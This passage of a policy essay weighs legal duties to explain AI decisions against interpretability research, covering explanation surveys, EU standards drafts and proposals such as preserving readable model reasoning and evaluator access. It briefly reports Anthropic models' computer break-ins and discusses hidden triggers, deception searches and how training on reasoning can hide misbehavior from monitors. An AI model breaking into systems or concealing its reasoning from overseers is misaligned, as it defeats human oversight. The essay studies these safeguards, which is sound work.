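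Even if they are right, this shows only that testing outputs is not enough, not that current methods for looking inside models can prove that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden trigger, and a tool finds 6 of them with no false alarms. It clears the other 94 models, 4 of which still have a trigger. A law that required a certificate of safety would create a market for such a tool even if no one had measured how many triggers it misses.

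### Different models, companies and budgets

Explaining decisions and searching for dangerous behavior mostly draw on different resources, although both arguments assume they draw on the same ones. A typical credit model takes in some columns of data and returns a number, so it can discriminate, but it can't break into computers. Much of the search for deception takes place at a few frontier developers and specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, and the money a bank saved by no longer explaining its refusals would not go to them.

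Recent US policy suggests that duties to explain and support for interpretability research can move in opposite directions. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its strict guidance on explaining credit refusals. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan could not fund the program by itself, but its case for interpretability did not depend on what lenders owe refused borrowers. DARPA's earlier program on explainable AI, which started in 2017, also had a military purpose, since soldiers needed to know when to trust an AI system.

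The separation is weaker where companies build high-stakes tools on frontier models. The language model that ranks job candidates for an employer may also run agents that write and execute code for another customer. The same staff can also work on both explanations and safety. If Anthropic sells interpretability commercially, as Amodei plans, work on a mortgage lender's explanations would take researchers' time away from looking for deception in models, though the sales could pay for more researchers.

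### What people use explanation tools for

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* found through interviews in 2019 that explanation tools mostly served engineers, not the people affected by decisions. A newer survey suggests that the law is a minor reason for using these tools. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could name several goals.

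| Goal or practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| Increasing trust | 58.8% |
| Debugging a model | 52.9% |
| Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |

The 8.8% represents only three people, so the true share among similar people could be from about 2% to 24%. A survey of banks' compliance departments would presumably give a very different answer. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that most work on explanation is done to meet legal duties.

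The survey also weakens the argument that duties to explain do harm by encouraging people to settle for plausible explanations. Many respondents judged explanations by whether they agreed with experts, and about half chose a method because it was easy to use or popular, compared with 29.4% who cited rigorous research behind it. Few respondents were trying to comply with a law, so people evidently settle for plausible explanations without legal pressure. Such pressure might make the habit worse, but it can't be the main cause.

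Feature attribution doesn't dominate research on explainability, though one would expect it to if the duties were drawing researchers away from models' internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, were the subject of 31%, mechanistic interpretability of 19%, and feature attribution of 18%. The categories overlap, and the language model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a small sample. The count can't show what people would have studied if the GDPR had never existed. But the methods that safety researchers use were getting at least as much attention as feature attribution, the method companies rely on most.

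Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves want researchers to settle what explanations are for before inventing more ways to produce them. They found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. They exempt work on internals from this criticism if it mainly aims at scientific understanding.

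### Which methods carry over to language models

Attribution software used on credit models is of limited use on a language model. A tool such as SHAP would have to run the model on many versions of a prompt, each with different words removed. A 1,000-word prompt has $2^{1000}$ such versions, so the tool can try only a tiny sample. It would also miss any hidden trigger that the prompt doesn't contain.

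The idea behind attribution is more useful when researchers apply it to a model's internals. In the loan formula, an input's share was its weight times the difference between its value and the average. For a neural network, researchers can run two prompts, take the difference in a component's activity, and multiply it by how strongly the output $F$ responds to small changes in that activity:

$$\Delta F \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

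A large value suggests that the component matters. Researchers can then test this by copying the component's activity from one run into the other. Sengupta and colleagues report that on the public benchmark MIB, attribution methods often beat sparse autoencoder features at finding the circuits behind a behavior.

Counterfactuals also carry over to the search for dangerous behavior. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins, it changed the evidence in the transcript and re-ran the model, much as one might test whether one fewer missed payment would have changed a loan decision. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the investigators had to compare rates over many runs. The method needed only the transcript and the model, not compliance software.

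In credit scoring, a model simple enough to read is the option most likely to expose a hidden rule. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Cynthia Rudin, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but acknowledge that no language model is known to be readable by design. A strict duty to explain can therefore push a lender toward a simpler model, but it can't do the same for a language model developer.

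### Lawyers, engineers and draft standards

How much safety researchers can reuse also depends on what legally counts as an explanation, which lawyers and engineers don't yet agree on. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes a study in which legal experts were shown explanations of credit decisions, generated by several technical methods. The study could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. It appeared shortly before the CJEU ruled in CK's case, so experts might be more confident today. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* mentions a similar result in tax law, where lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they usually worked with.

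Part of the problem is that the two groups seldom meet. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, one expert said that "the different disciplines are not talking to each other". Another was unfamiliar with research on "contestability", designers' term for people's ability to challenge a decision, and preferred the word "redress". European laws also differ in what they require of an explanation, so a tool that satisfies one law may be useless for another. Depending on the law, the explanation has to be clear to a refused borrower, let a company director check whether an AI system's advice is plausible, or show a court in a product liability case what caused the harm.

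Standards could settle some of this. Ramachandram and colleagues note that few regulations define a "sufficient" explanation and most don't say how to evaluate one. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have that job for the AI Act. Once the EU has officially adopted a standard, authorities presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The work has been slow, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026.

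One of the drafts covers transparency and, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, applies to all sectors. Another, on human oversight, was open for public comment in Germany until October 7, 2026. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes tests for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too much) and support and training for the people who interpret a system's outputs, but no heading concerns whether an explanation is faithful. Companies can also use ISO's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), but following it does not establish compliance with the AI Act.

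CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), may be more useful for safety than any of these. It covers records that help people analyze hazardous situations and notice substantial changes to a system, and it has developers keep reassessing which events to log. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching transcripts, which is good evidence that detailed records can reveal dangerous behavior. But the AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, not to a developer's own tests of a frontier model. These duties also don't depend on a right to an explanation, so they are a better argument for keeping records than for explaining decisions.

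Nobody seems to have measured whether companies with a duty to explain find more hidden faults than similar companies without one. Nobody seems to know how often companies train language models to give reasons that will satisfy a regulator, either. Colorado's new disclosure rules for banks could allow a partial test of the first question from January 2027. With the banks' consent, researchers could plant a hidden rule in copies of credit models at banks inside and outside the state, then compare how many banks in each group find it. The test would cover lenders but not developers of frontier models.

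### Duties that could serve both aims

Lawmakers could also change what the duties require. The proposals below differ in who would benefit and in what they would cost.

| Proposal | Gain for affected people | Gain for safety researchers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search credit models for hidden rules | Someone may find unfair rules that no refusal letter shows | Small | Computing time |
| Preserve readable reasoning | Better evidence when a language model helped decide | Signs of misbehavior in the text | Limits on how developers train models |
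| Give evaluators internal access | An expert can check a model on their behalf | Tests that need more than outputs | Security and scarce staff |
| Build in audit hooks | Possibly a record of what produced a decision | The same record, for any behavior | Less capable models and immature tools |

The search would be easy for a lender. In the loan example, one application in 10,000 contains the special word, so 100,000 past applications would contain it about ten times. The lender could take one refused application, replace its employer field with each of the 100,000 past entries, and look for unusual scores. At 1,000 scores per second, this would take less than two minutes, and the jump from 340 to 540 would be obvious. A rule that required particular entries in two fields at once would be much harder to find. With 100,000 entries for each field, trying every pair would mean calculating 10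 billion scores, which would take almost four months at the same speed. A language model's prompt has no fixed fields, so this method would be of little use in searching for deception.

A duty to preserve readable reasoning would help more with language models, but it is harder to write. A simple version would forbid developers to reward or penalize anything a model writes while reasoning. That would rule out Google's accident, but also some useful training. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded its R1 model for reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A law could allow training that makes reasoning easier to read and forbid training on its content, but regulators would need access to training records to tell the two apart. The duty might also become less useful, since newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their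 reasoning.

Sending the raw reasoning to affected people would probably be a mistake. If rejected job candidates could read it, an employer would have a strong incentive to make it presentable. The employer could instead give candidates a separate explanation and keep the raw text for authorities and evaluators, who could compare the two. If the explanation cites a lack of experience but the raw reasoning repeatedly mentions the candidate's age, the authority could start by investigating whether age affected the decision.

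Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need a model's parameters and internal activity, so outsiders can use them only on models that developers have made openly available, while much of the safety concern is about proprietary ones. Internal access would remove this obstacle, but people outside the field often lack the expertise to use these methods. A regulator would have to hire specialists whom frontier developers also want, and keep the parameters secure. If lawmakers extended the right of access to the parameters of credit models, the same specialists could look for hidden rules there.

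Audit hooks are the most ambitious of the four proposals and the least ready. Sengupta and colleagues accept that designing a model to be inspectable can make it less capable, and that the tools and trained staff do not yet exist on the necessary scale. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a compelling account of a model's internals fails under scrutiny. Barez and colleagues list false confidence and opportunity costs among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, so the main objections to refusal letters also apply to research on model internals.

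Lan and colleagues say that safety-critical industries leave many interpretability findings unused because nobody can certify them. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications and failed results and gradually turn them into minimal guidelines for auditors. They also caution that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before it has been tested in practice. If a law required evidence about a model's circuits today, developers would probably submit polished reports that no regulator could check.
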